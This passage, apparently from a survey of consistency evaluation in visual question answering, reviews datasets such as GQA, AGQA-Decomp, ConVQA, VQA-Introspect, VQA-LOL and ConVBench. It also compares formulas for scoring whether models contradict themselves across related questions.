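When a question depended on an object being absent or unique, Hudson and Manning checked the image with object detectors, which are models that find and label objects. They set a low detection threshold so that the detectors reported even doubtful objects. An object counted as absent only if the detectors did not find it, and as unique only if they found no other object of the same class. A missed object could lead to a wrong answer, whereas a false detection only removes a usable question. When the detectors could not confirm that an apple was the only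 one, the software had to describe it more specifically, for example as the apple to the left of the refrigerator.

These checks are imperfect. The detectors were trained on Visual Genome, so they may miss the kinds of object that its annotators tended to skip. Looking for other objects of the same class rules out a second plate but not a white napkin. Ruling out the napkin would require the colour of everything near the plate, and the scene graphs record only about one to three attributes for each object.

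Hudson and Manning had people answer 4,000 random questions, and the majority answer matched the official one 89.3% of the time. The other 10.7% includes human mistakes as well as wrong or ambiguous questions. People's consistency score was 98.4%, which suggests that few of the implied answers are wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues had people judge the implications without seeing the image, but Hudson and Manning do not report a test of this kind.

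### Compared with rules for free text

GQA has a program for each question, so it avoids the parsing errors that affected the SQuAD questions. Its implied questions can also be more varied than those for VQA, which are all yes/no. The answer can be a name or one of the options given in the question, and a question can combine several relations. The software can check the answers against the scene graph.

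The main drawback is that the questions are synthetic, and Hudson and Manning acknowledge that they are less natural than those in other datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues worry that models could overfit to the way the questions were generated, or to the implications themselves, many of which are simple spatial rules like swapping left and right. A model could learn that rule as a pattern of words without getting any better at locating objects.

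An experiment by Hudson and Manning gives some idea of how far GQA differs from questions that people write. They trained MAC, a model designed for multi-step questions, on GQA and tested it on VQA, where it scored 52.1%. When trained on VQA instead, it scored 68.3%. They see the 52.1% as a sign that GQA's questions are realistic, and it is about the same as the 51.6% scored by a simpler model trained on VQA. But the 16-point gap between MAC's two scores is large, and wording is probably not the only cause, since the two datasets also cover different kinds of question.

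GQA has no counting questions, which make up 10.3% of VQA v2.0, so a GQA test would not catch a model that reports one bird and then two birds in the same photograph. GQA also leaves out questions about people's reasons and about written text. Ribeiro and colleagues count implications for only about 54% of the questions GQA does include, a smaller share than their own rules cover in VQA or SQuAD.

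Measuring consistency also takes more work than measuring accuracy, because the official scoring script needs answers to the full set of validation questions, not just the balanced ones. In *gqa evaluation*, an adapted copy of the script, haotian-liu (2023) uses the smaller file of balanced questions and disables the consistency calculation, so this version measures only accuracy.

Jing and colleagues also criticize the implied questions as uneven and repetitive. In their examples, one source question has a single implied question and another has 27, most of them similar or identical. "What is the black bike leaning on?" leads to "What is the bike leaning on?", which is close to a paraphrase. They conclude that GQA's implied questions cannot be used to evaluate consistency of reasoning. This seems too strong, since they show only two examples and the question about red fruit is clearly not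 a paraphrase. But because of the repetition, the number of implied questions overstates how much the test covers.

Their alternative, GQA-Sub, uses the same programs and scene graphs to ask about what the source question takes for granted. If the source question is about an animal watching a black television above a DVD player, the new questions include "Is there a DVD player?" and one about the colour of the television. Jing and colleagues generated about 396,000 sub-questions and tested three models on source questions with at least one sub-question. When a model answered the source question correctly, it got all the sub-questions right only 56% to 59% of the time.

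### Splitting questions about video

Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to video in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*. They started with AGQA, a dataset of 2.3 million questions about 9,600 videos of people handling everyday objects. AGQA's questions also come with functional programs, which the researchers split into smaller and smaller parts.

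For example, "What is the first object that the person is touching?" has the program

first(objects(objExists(person), relationExists(touching)))

The innermost parts become "Does a person exist?" and "Is the person touching something?" Together they make up "What is the person touching?", and adding "first" gives the original question. The resulting graph links each question to its parts, with an average of 11.49 sub-questions per original question. The new dataset, AGQA-Decomp, has 4.55 million sub-questions.

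Gandhi and colleagues wrote ten types of consistency rule to connect the answers. If the answer to "Is the person holding a cup and touching a dish?" is "yes", the answer to each half must be "yes". If it is "no", at least one half must be "no", but the rule can't determine which. Some "no" answers don't determine any other answer. For example, if nobody is touching anything, there may or may not be a person in the video. To get more existence questions with the answer "no", the researchers paid workers to mark which objects were missing from 88 of the videos.

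They used three main measures. Compositional accuracy (CA) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when it has answered all their immediate sub-questions correctly. "Right for the wrong reasons" (RWR) is the same share when the model has got at least one sub-question wrong:

CA = *P*(question right | all sub-questions right)

RWR = *P*(question right | at least one sub-question wrong)

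A model that builds its answers from the parts should have a high CA and a lower RWR. Internal consistency (IC) measures contradictions directly, by comparing the model's answers with each other rather than with the official answers. It is the share of checks the model passes for each rule, averaged across rules so that common rules don't dominate.

The researchers trained and tested three models from 2019 and 2020:

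| Model | CA | RWR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 74.6% | 46.2% | 47.6% |
| HME | 49.3% | 25.3% | 54.3% |
| PSAC | 61.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% |

On average, the models passed only about half of the consistency checks. They did worst on questions that offer a choice, such as "Is the person holding a cup before or after smiling at something?" If a model answers "before", it should also answer "yes" when asked whether the person held the cup before smiling and "no" when asked whether it was after. The three models passed between 0.5% and 10% of these checks.

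HME has the highest internal consistency partly because it answers "no" to almost every yes/no question of most types, which passes many checks. For questions of the form "Is the person touching a dish?", HME passed 96% of the checks that involved a "no" answer but only 27% of those that involved a "yes". Gandhi and colleagues also found that internal consistency correlated negatively with accuracy for all three models, most strongly for HME (−0.53).

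The RWR scores are harder to interpret than their name suggests. Suppose a question asks whether the person in a video is touching a dish and holding a cup, when the person is touching a dish but not holding a cup. A model that misses the dish will answer "no" to each half and, correctly, "no" to the whole question. Its answers are consistent, and the last follows from the other two, but the case still raises its RWR score. Gandhi and colleagues treat high RWR scores on such "and" questions as evidence that HME and PSAC don't understand conjunction, but those scores alone don't show this.

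Wrong official answers in the dataset can also distort CA and RWR, but not internal consistency. For 84.4% of a sample of questions, at least two of three workers judged the official answer correct. One cause of the errors is that AGQA's scene graphs record only the objects that a person interacts with, so they leave out much of the background.

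## Question sets that test logical and commonsense consistency

The tests described so far start from one question and derive others from its answer. Researchers can also start from a fact about the image and group several questions around it, or pair questions that people would expect to have matching answers. Some of these question sets depend only on the meaning of words like "white" or "and". Others depend on knowledge about the world, such as what pepperoni is made of. They cover more of what people would call a contradiction, but make it harder to tell whether a model has contradicted itself or made a mistake.

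### Several questions about one fact

ConVQA, the dataset that Ray and colleagues built in 2019, has a logical part and a commonsense part. For the logical part, they took scene graphs from Visual Genome, which is also where GQA's come from, and split them into triples such as "sofa, on, floor". Each triple counts as one "visual fact". A program then inserts the words into templates. From the fact that a cup is white, it produces

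- Is the cup white? yes
- Is the cup black? no
- What color is cup? white

The program gets from "white" to "black" and "color" using WordNet and word lists that the researchers made by hand. XAITK's web page *The Consistent Visual Question Answering (ConVQA) Dataset* mentions lists of antonyms (white and black) and more general terms (white and color). Other templates ask whether an object is present or how two objects are related. The researchers filtered out objects that are rare or don't stand out in the picture.

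This gave 880,141 question-answer pairs on 70,292 images, grouped into 255,910 sets with an average of about 3.4 pairs each. Any mistake in a scene graph ends up in the questions, so Ray and colleagues had three crowd workers remove wrong or unnatural pairs from part of the test data. The cleaned test set has 12,325 pairs on 725 images, about 6% of the images set aside for testing.

Every answer in a ConVQA set follows from a shared fact rather than from a source question, so one answer doesn't always imply another. A white cup isn't black, but a cup that isn't black could be any other colour. If the cup is white, a model that answers "green" to "What color is cup?" and "no" to "Is the cup black?" is wrong about the colour but doesn't contradict itself. To find contradictions, a tester has to know which question-answer pairs in the set imply which others.

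### What the pizza question needs

Crowd workers wrote the commonsense part. Ray and colleagues showed them question-answer pairs from VQA v2.0 and asked for "intelligent rephrases", which were to avoid simple rewording and take common sense to answer consistently. The workers wrote about 3.5 pairs per image for 6,439 images. The researchers then dropped images that also appeared in the logical part's training data, which left 3,608, including 1,590 for testing.

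One of their examples is a vegetarian pizza. If the answer to "Is it a vegetarian pizza?" is "yes", the answer to "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" should be "no". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The pizza is vegetarian.
2. Vegetarian food contains no meat.
3. Pepperoni is meat.
4. So there is no pepperoni on the pizza.

The source answer supplies only the first line. The second is part of what "vegetarian" means, and the third is a fact about food that the reader has to supply. That fact has exceptions, since some pepperoni is made from plants. Once the second and third lines are added, though, the conclusion follows as strictly as it does in the cup example. The cup and couch examples also assume that the object has only one colour. Logical and commonsense implication therefore differ partly in how much the reader has to add and how reliable the additions are.

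Some of the additions are close to opinions. In one pair, the answer to "Is the bun processed?" is "yes", and Ray and colleagues treat "no" as the consistent answer to "Is that hot dog bun healthy?" Many people would accept the first answer but dispute the second.

Ray and colleagues also trained a classifier on the logical part to sort pairs of questions and answers into consistent, inconsistent and unrelated. It was 90% accurate on logical test data, but only 64% accurate when they mixed in commonsense pairs. The drop is probably due partly to missing background knowledge and partly to unfamiliar wording, since its training questions all came from templates.

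The need for background knowledge also makes failures harder to interpret. If a model answers "yes" to both pizza questions, at least one answer is almost certainly wrong, but the model may not have learned what pepperoni is, rather than having failed to connect the two answers. That explanation is much less plausible for the white cup example.

### Reasoning questions and the facts behind them

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset that links difficult questions to simpler ones. It divides VQA questions into perception and reasoning questions. Perception questions, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?", ask only about what is visible, including objects, their properties and positions, written text and simple activities. Answering a reasoning question, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", also requires logic or knowledge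 about the world.

Reasoning questions aren't necessarily harder than perception questions. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square one is a perception task, but arguably harder than judging whether a banana is ripe, which requires reasoning. They also admit that the sharp division between the two types simplifies a continuum.

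Their dataset, VQA-Introspect, pairs each reasoning question with the perception questions it rests on. They built it in several steps:

1. They wrote rules to filter out perception questions, many of which follow obvious patterns. Questions starting with "How many" alone make up 11% of the data. The rules left 18% of VQA as likely reasoning questions.
2. They trained crowd workers to tell the two groups apart. Of the 540 workers who passed a first test, they selected 144 by checking their work by hand.
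3. The workers confirmed which questions needed reasoning. The researchers also dropped questions whose answers people disagreed about, which left about 13% of VQA.
4. Three workers wrote perception questions and answers for each remaining question.

The workers wrote about 238,000 sub-questions for 77,000 reasoning questions. For "Is the airplane taking off or landing?", one sub-question is "Are the wheels out?" For a question about whether a giraffe is at the zoo, they asked whether there is a fence around it and whether the grass is shorter than three inches. Only 24% of sub-questions share a noun phrase with the main question, so most of them could not have come from grammar rules like those for VQA.

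Selvaraju and colleagues then tested whether the sub-questions contain enough information. Workers answered the reasoning question using the sub-questions and their answers, without seeing the image. For 89.3% of the questions, at least two of three workers got it right, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar check for VQA and SQuAD, but Selvaraju and colleagues' workers had several source answers to combine.

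In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) apply the same idea to visual puzzles with a smaller dataset. They collected 150 images from IQ-style tests, each with a reasoning question, and hand-wrote a perception question for each image, such as "How many triangles are in the figure?" They designed the perception questions to be relevant to the puzzles, which is a weaker requirement than having one answer determine the other.

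### Joining and negating questions

Common sense plays almost no part in VQA-LOL, in which logical words do all the work. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *VQA-LOL*, started with yes/no questions from VQA v2.0 to which all the workers had given the same answer, about a fifth of the dataset. They then negated these questions and joined them in pairs with "and" or "or". The rules of logic determine the new answers, as in this example about a man in front of an open fridge:

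| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there beer? | yes |
| Is the man wearing shoes? | no |
| Is the man not wearing shoes? | yes |
| Is there beer and is the man wearing shoes? | no |
| Is there beer or is the man wearing shoes? | yes |
| Is there no beer or is the man wearing shoes? | no |

If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the original questions, a joined question has the form

*Q** = *Q̂*₁ ∘ *Q̂*₂

where ∘ is "and" or "or" and each *Q̂* is either the original question or its negation. That gives eight joined questions, plus the two negations, for each pair. The first dataset, VQA-Compose, has 1.25 million questions made this way. The second, VQA-Supplement, has 2.55 million. It also draws on lists of the objects in each photograph and on captions, which Gokhale and colleagues turned into extra yes/no questions. For questions about absent objects, they chose something similar to an object that is present,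 such as a wine glass for a photograph with a bottle.

Here, the answers to two source questions logically determine the answer to a third, but everyday English doesn't always follow formal logic. Gokhale and colleagues give the example of "Did you eat the pizza and did you like it?", to which a person might reply "Yes, but I did not like it", although the logical answer is "no". People can also take a question with "or" as asking which of the two is true.

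Negation causes a more serious problem. The program negates a question by adding "no" or "not" before a verb, preposition or noun phrase, so "Are all the men wearing ties?" becomes "Are all the men not wearing ties?" If only one of three men is wearing a tie, the answer to the first question is "no", so the truth table gives "yes" for the second. But most people would take the second question to ask whether none of the men is wearing a tie, and would answer "no" again. A model that gives both sensible answers therefore looks inconsistent.

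Some questions in VQA-Supplement are also easier than they look. If there is a cell phone in the picture, the answer to "Is he wearing a hat or is there a cell phone?" is "yes" whether or not he is wearing a hat. Gokhale and colleagues note that a model can answer many such questions just by recognising which objects are present. Even so, a leading 2020 model without special training scored about 50% on both datasets, the same as guessing.

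More recent work has used language models instead of templates to negate questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *NegVQA* this way from existing datasets, producing 7,379 questions with two answer choices each. They found that 20 vision-language models did much worse on the negated questions than on the originals.

Multiple-choice questions also provide strict implications. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) splits each multiple-choice question into yes/no questions, one for each option. If exactly one option is correct, choosing an option implies "yes" to it and "no" to all the others. Checking this doesn't require labeled answers. The paper also describes two earlier benchmarks that group questions. ConBench puts each problem in yes/no, multiple-choice and open form. NaturalBench combines two similar images with two similar questions,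 and each question has a different answer for each image. This prevents models from doing well by guessing from the question alone, but it doesn't test implication, because the answers for one image imply nothing about the answers for the other.

### Question pairs drafted by a vision-language model

ConVBench is a benchmark from July 2026 that aims at more difficult visual reasoning. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, pair each image with two questions that they call logically equivalent. (Liqiang Jing, the first author, is not the Jing who led the work on GQA-Sub.) The questions fall into six categories:

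| Category | What the questions are about |
|---|---|
| Action and state | What stage an action has reached |
| Complex counting | Counting despite mirrors, reflections or hidden objects |
| Spatial reasoning | Positions in scenes with at least five objects |
| Causal and intent | Why something happened or what someone is trying to do |
| Commonsense reasoning | Plausible explanations of a scene |
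| Temporal perception | Clocks, time of day, before and after |

Most of the images come from COCO, the photograph collection behind VQA. For four of the categories, the researchers searched the captions for words such as "mirror" or "clock". GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from OpenAI, received each image, usually with its caption and the positions of its objects, and drafted a "direct" yes/no question and an "indirect" question with two options. The commonsense category builds on an existing dataset, VCR, which already supplied the indirect questions, so GPT-4.1 wrote only the direct ones.

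People then checked every pair against the image. They accepted 57% of the drafts, corrected 22% and removed 21%. GPT-4.1 made these errors even though it could see the image. GPT-5.1 made far fewer errors when Fan and colleagues used it to rewrite open questions, but that task was much simpler and GPT-5.1 started from the right answer.

The paper's counts conflict, however. The accepted, corrected and removed pairs add up to 686, which is also the stated size of the finished benchmark. Removing 147 pairs should have left 539, but the scores imply a test of 686 pairs, since they match category sizes of 176, 103, 103, 103, 101 and 100. Either the researchers replaced the removed pairs, or those pairs are still in the benchmark, or the breakdown is wrong.

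### When a pair stops being an implication

Goel and colleagues objected in 2020 that some of the questions from Ray and colleagues are not implied. In their example, the source question is "Has he worn sneaker?", with the answer "yes", and the supposedly entailed question is "Where is this photo?", with the answer "street". One can infer almost nothing about the place from the shoes. Like Ribeiro and colleagues, they count a question as implied only if the source question and answer are enough to answer it.

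They are right about this pair, but it comes from a question generator that Ray and colleagues trained to produce extra training data, not from the ConVQA test sets. A pair that Ray and colleagues use to compare two models has a milder form of the same problem. The answer to "How many people are skiing?" is "2", and the answer to "How many people are snowboarding?" is "0". Two skiers don't rule out a snowboarder, so a model that answers "2" to both questions may have miscounted without contradicting itself.

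One way to sort these cases is to write down what each step needs in addition to the source answer:

| Source answer | Second answer | What the step also needs |
|---|---|---|
| There is beer, and the man is not wearing shoes | "Is there beer and is the man wearing shoes?" no | Nothing |
| The cup is white | "Is the cup black?" no | The cup has one colour |
| The pizza is vegetarian | "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" no | Pepperoni is meat |
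| The bananas are mostly yellow | "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" yes | Yellow bananas are usually ripe |
| There is a number 70 on the cake | "Is cake for the girl or other one?" someone not visible | The 70 is an age, and the girl in the photograph is young |

The cake example comes from the instructions Jing and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 for writing training questions. It differs from the others because the missing information is about this particular photograph. Someone who knows about pizza can work out the pepperoni answer without seeing the image, but general knowledge won't tell them how old the girl is. It seems sensible to call a pair a commonsense implication only if the missing premise is generally true, and the implication is then as reliable as that premise. If the premise is a further fact about the image, the second question is a new question about the image.

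Selvaraju and colleagues count a model as inconsistent if it answers a reasoning question correctly but gets a perception sub-question wrong, which is a contradiction only if the reasoning answer implies the perception answer. Their experiment with the hidden images tested the reverse, whether the perception answers are enough to give the reasoning answer. They decided that testing whether each perception answer is necessary would be too hard, because workers would have to think of every possible way to answer the main question. As they note, a model might judge a banana to be ripe from its black spots. It could then be wrong about whether the banana is green or yellow and still have a good reason for its answer, although they think a shortcut or a lucky guess is more likely.

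Tascon-Morales and colleagues also doubt that a perception question is always sufficient. For example, knowing that the grass is short isn't enough to conclude that a giraffe is in a zoo. The experiment doesn't show that any single sub-question would have been enough, because the workers saw all the sub-questions for an image together.

To find out how the pairs are actually related, Tascon-Morales and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs of yes/no questions from VQA-Introspect by hand:

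| Relation between the two statements | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The second implies the first, but not the reverse | 60% |
| Each implies the other | 17% |
| Neither implies the other | 12% |
| The first implies the second, but not the reverse | 11% |

About one pair in eight has no implication in either direction, although workers wrote the sub-questions to support the main question. The paper does not say whether the reasoning question or the perception question comes first in each pair. If the reasoning question comes first, its answer implies the perception answer in only 28% of pairs, and the measure that Selvaraju and colleagues use would be logically justified only for those pairs. If the perception question comes first, the figure is 77%. Tascon-Morales and colleagues also allow for common sense in the labels, accepting "vegetarian" and "no meat" as equivalent, so a stricter reading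 would lower either figure.

ConVBench is further from strict implication, although it uses the word "equivalent". Jing and colleagues call two questions equivalent if the answer to one can be inferred from the image and the answer to the other. This definition excludes very little if taken literally, because anyone who can see the image can usually answer both questions. They even told GPT-4.1 that the indirect answer should be difficult to infer from the direct answer alone, which is the opposite of what Ribeiro and colleagues required.

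Their main example is a photograph of a baseball player. The answer to "Has the batter already hit the ball?" is "yes", and the ball is flying away from the batter. The second fact follows from the first by common sense, since a hit ball normally flies away from the bat, although a fielder may already have thrown it back. The reverse inference is weaker because a ball also moves away from a batter who swings and misses, so this is at best a commonsense implication in one direction.

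The same is true of a pair of questions about a clock, one on whether it is afternoon and the other on whether the time is closer to lunchtime or midnight. Most afternoon times are closer to lunchtime, but so is 11 a.m.

People checked the official answers against the photograph, so a model that answers "yes" and "towards" about the baseball has certainly made a mistake, and its answers are hard to reconcile. The answers "no" and "away" describe a missed ball, which is wrong for this photograph but coherent. ConVBench counts both cases as inconsistent because it treats the two questions as equivalent.

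## How consistency is scored

Once a model has answered a set of related questions, there are several ways to turn its answers into a consistency score. The results can differ widely, as these ten answers from an imaginary model show:

| Photograph | Question | Role | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bird | How many birds? | Source | 1 | 1 |
| | Is there 1 bird? | Equivalence | no | yes |
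| | Are there 2 birds? | Mutual exclusion | yes | no |
| | Are there any birds? | Necessary condition | yes | yes |
| Bathroom | What room is this? | Source | bathroom | bathroom |
| | Is this a bathroom? | Equivalence | yes | yes |
| | Is this a kitchen? | Mutual exclusion | no | no |
| Red rose | What colour is the rose? | Source | pink | red |
| | Is the rose red? | Equivalence | yes | yes |
| | Is the rose white? | Mutual exclusion | no | no |

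The bird answers follow the real case from 2019, except that the real model also denied that there were any birds. The imaginary model contradicts itself about the bird, since it reports both one bird and two, and about the rose, which it calls pink and then red. Seven of its ten answers are right, so its accuracy is 70%. Its consistency depends on the formula:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled score of Ribeiro and colleagues | 60% |
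| GQA consistency | 66.7% |
| ConVQA perfect consistency | 33.3% |
| ConVQA average consistency | 72.2% |
| 2023 ratio of Tascon-Morales and colleagues | 71.4% |
| ConVBench consistency | 33.3% |
| ConVBench robust accuracy | 33.3% |

The last two rows use only the source questions and their equivalences, because ConVBench compares two questions at a time and treats them as equivalent.

### Scores that require a correct source answer

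For each source question *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of implied questions and *r*ᵢ the number of those that the model gets right. Ribeiro and colleagues take the source questions that a model answered correctly and measure how often it also gets the implied questions right:

pooled consistency = Σ *s*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ*n*ᵢ

The model got the source question right for the bird and the bathroom. It then correctly answered one of the three implied questions for the bird and both for the bathroom, for a total of three out of five, or 60%.

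Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how they combine the three types of implication, but their figures fit pooling all the implications together. SAAA, a simple baseline model, scored 76.6% on equivalences, 42.3% on mutual exclusion and 90.2% on necessary conditions. The plain average of these is 69.7%, but the paper reports 72.7%, which is close to the average weighted by each type's coverage. Mutual exclusion makes up only about a quarter of the implications, so a model can do badly on it and still have a respectable overall score.

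For GQA, Hudson and Manning first work out a score for each correctly answered source question and then average those scores:

GQA consistency = Σ *s*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) / Σ *s*ᵢ

The bird question scores 1/3 and the bathroom question scores 1, so the average is 66.7%. The two formulas give the same result if every source question has the same number of implied questions, but in GQA the number varies a lot. Suppose one source question has a single implied question, which the model gets wrong, and another has 27, all of which it gets right. The pooled score is 27/28, or 96.4%, while the GQA score is 50%. Averaging by source question stops long, repetitive lists from dominating the result, but it gives that single implied question as much weight as the other 27 together.

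Both scores have the advantage that every failure is a real contradiction, as long as the implication is valid and the official answers are correct. Selvaraju and colleagues score their reasoning questions similarly but report the failure rate. When models answered the reasoning question correctly, they got the perception sub-question wrong 28.14% of the time, although not all of these failures are contradictions.

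However, neither score can detect the contradiction about the rose. The model got the source question wrong, so the formulas leave out all its answers about that photograph.

A related problem is that the test uses different questions for each model. Suppose the imaginary model had answered "3" to "How many birds?" and left its other answers unchanged. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, but both consistency scores would rise to 100%, because only the bathroom would still count. A weak model that gets only easy source questions right may therefore face easier implied questions than a strong one. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing two models only on source questions both answered correctly.

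Hudson and Manning argue that consistency is harder to achieve by guessing than accuracy. But one of their baselines, a network that received the image and no question, had a consistency of 62.4% with an accuracy of only 17.8%. This network has to give the same answer to every question about an image. If that answer is "yes" and is right for the source question, it will often be right for implied questions too. A consistency score of 62% therefore doesn't show that a model has understood any of the questions or connected them.

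### Scores for a whole set of questions

ConVQA has no source questions, only sets of questions about the same fact. Ray and colleagues therefore score each set as a whole. Perfect consistency is the share of sets in which the model answers every question correctly. Average consistency is the accuracy within each set, averaged over all sets. If set *j* has *m*ⱼ questions, of which the model gets *c*ⱼ right, and there are *N* sets, then

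perfect consistency = (number of sets with *c*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ) / *N*

average consistency = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ⱼ / *m*ⱼ)

Applying this to the ten answers requires grouping each source question with its implied questions. Only the bathroom set has every answer right, so perfect consistency is 1/3. Accuracy is 2/4 in the bird set, 3/3 in the bathroom set and 2/3 in the rose set, for an average of 72.2%.

Average consistency is a version of accuracy. Its calculation doesn't compare answers with each other, and it equals accuracy when all sets have the same size. Ray and colleagues report both figures for six versions of a model on the logical and commonsense parts of ConVQA, and the two differ by no more than about one percentage point in all twelve cases. The name is misleading because a model could give contradictory answers in every set and still have a high average.

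Perfect consistency is much stricter, but it depends heavily on the size of the sets. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all *k* questions in a set right is

*P*(all *k* right) = *p*ᵏ

With an accuracy of 70%, this gives 49% for two questions, 34% for three, 24% for four and less than 3% for ten. The figure falls because each added question is another chance to make a mistake, not because the model has become less consistent.

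On ConVQA, the baseline model of Ray and colleagues had an accuracy of 70.3% on the logical questions but a perfect consistency of only 36.3%. The logical sets have about 3.4 questions on average, and independent errors would give a perfect consistency of roughly 30% for sets of that size. The cleaned test sets may be a little smaller, which would raise this figure. A model that made mistakes at random would therefore show most of the drop from accuracy to perfect consistency, even if it had no special difficulty connecting its answers.

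Answers to related questions usually aren't independent, though. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* uses an all-or-nothing score for groups of paraphrases, called the consensus score. It takes every possible subset of *k* questions from a group and calculates the share in which all the answers are correct. For a group of *n* questions with *c* correct answers, this is

CS(*k*) = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

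where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. MUTAN, one of the models tested, scored 56.7% for single questions and 32.8% for all four questions in a group. Independent errors would have given about 10% for four, so the model tended to get the wordings of a question all right or all wrong.

Fixing *k* also makes groups of different sizes comparable. In the worked example, the bird set has four questions and the other two sets have three. For *k* = 2, the bird set has six possible pairs of questions, and the model gets both right in one of them. It gets both right in all three bathroom pairs and in one of the three rose pairs. The average of these three fractions is 50%.

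All-or-nothing scores don't distinguish contradictions from other errors. The rose set would still fail if the model had called the rose pink and then denied that it was red, even though those two answers are consistent.

### Counting broken implications

Tascon-Morales and colleagues count the implications themselves. An implication is broken if the model affirms its condition and denies its consequence. If a test contains *M* implications and the model breaks *V* of them, then

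consistency ratio = 1 − *V* / *M*

The worked example has seven implications from a source question to an implied question: three for the bird, two for the bathroom and two for the rose. The model violates two of them, both about the bird, so the ratio is 1 − 2/7, or 71.4%.

The rose implications count as kept, because the model denied their condition (that the rose is red) when it answered "pink". This is why the ratio is higher than the pooled score of 60%, although both formulas find the same two violations. The pooled score divides by the five implications whose source answer the model got right, and the ratio divides by all seven. If *A* is the number of implications whose condition the model affirms, the two are related by

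1 − ratio = (*A* / *M*) × (1 − pooled score)

If two models have the same pooled score, the one that answers fewer source questions correctly will have the higher ratio. A model that answered "banana" to every question about the three photographs would break no implications and score 100%.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, had already described this problem for models that judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They measure global violation, the share of all examples in which a model breaks a rule, and conditional violation, the share among only those examples where the rule's condition holds. One of their rules is that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A version of the language model BERT broke this rule in 18.6% of all pairs tested, and in 60.3% of the pairs for which it predicted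 a contradiction in at least one order.

Both figures are correct. The global figure measures how much of the dataset the violations affect, and the conditional figure measures how reliably the model follows the rule when it applies. Li and colleagues point out that a model can lower its global violation by giving answers that don't meet the rules' conditions, and recommend looking at both measures.

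*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses the conditional version for statements about animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle has a tail". Its consistency score is 1 − *V* / *A*, where *V* is the number of broken implications and *A* is the number of implications whose condition the model labels true. For the seven implications in the worked example, this is the same as the pooled score, 60%.

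Logical equivalences can reveal the contradiction about the rose because they also hold in reverse. If "Is the rose red? yes" is true, then "What colour is the rose? red" must also be true. The model affirmed the first and denied the second, so it broke the reverse implication. Tascon-Morales and colleagues treat each equivalence as two implications, which adds three to the example. Three of the ten implications are now violated, so the ratio becomes 70%. The model affirms the conditions of seven implications and breaks three of those, so the conditional score of Kassner and colleagues becomes 57.1%.

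Each equivalence counts as two implications, one in each direction. A model can break only one of them, because breaking both would mean affirming and denying the same statement. Even a model that contradicted itself on every equivalence would therefore score 50%. A score of 75% means that half of the pairs contain a contradiction if the test consists entirely of equivalences, but only a quarter do if it consists entirely of one-way implications.

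Tascon-Morales and colleagues define inconsistency independently of whether the model's answers are correct, but their test takes its statements from the official answers. A model counts as affirming a statement only if it gives the official answer, so the formula treats all wrong answers alike. In one of their examples, about the severity of an eye disease, two models gave the wrong answers "2" and "yes", which were compatible. The formula would have counted conflicting wrong answers as consistent too.

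### Both right or both wrong

ConVBench has a simpler measure. Jing and colleagues count a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong. For their robust accuracy, both must be right:

ConVBench consistency = (pairs both right + pairs both wrong) / all pairs

robust accuracy = pairs both right / all pairs

In the worked example, the model answers only the source question correctly in the bird pair, both questions correctly in the bathroom pair, and only the equivalence correctly in the rose pair. Only the bathroom pair passes either test, so both scores are 33.3%. Unlike the pooled score, ConVBench's consistency score counts the contradiction about the rose.

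The following table shows how the pairwise scores treat each possible combination of answers:

| Source answer | Implied answer | Pooled and GQA scores | 2023 ratio, source to implied | ConVBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Right | Wrong | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Wrong | Right | Left out | Consistent | Inconsistent |
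| Wrong | Wrong | Left out | Consistent | Consistent |

The third row shows why ConVBench's formula works only for equivalences. If a model sees three birds where there is one, it will get "How many birds?" wrong and "Are there any birds?" right. Its answers agree, but the formula would count them as inconsistent.

The last row is a problem even for equivalences if a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose a model says the red rose is pink, and then answers "white" when asked whether it is red or white. Both answers are wrong and contradict each other, but ConVBench's formula would count the pair as consistent, as would the 2023 ratio in either direction.

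Two wrong answers to equivalent yes/no questions can't conflict, but many of ConVBench's pairs are only loosely related, so wrong answers to them can conflict. For a photograph of three people, the answer to both "Is there more than one person?" and "Are there fewer than five people?" is "yes". If a model answers "no" to both, its first answer implies that there is at most one person and its second implies that there are at least five.

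Pairs of wrong answers can make up most of a model's consistency score. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, a small vision-language model, had an average consistency of 62.1% on ConVBench and a robust accuracy of 4.4%. The difference, 57.7%, is the share of pairs in which both answers were wrong. Guessing at random between two options would give a consistency of 50% and a robust accuracy of 25%, so the model did better than guessing on consistency but far worse on robust accuracy. The cause may be the wording of its answers rather than its reasoning. If the scoring program can't match a model's wording, it marks all the answers wrong and counts the pairs as consistent.

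### Partial matches in SQuAD

The formulas so far require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is easy for a yes/no question, but in SQuAD a model's answer may include slightly too many or too few words. Ribeiro and colleagues count an answer to an implied SQuAD question as consistent if it has any overlap with the expected answer.

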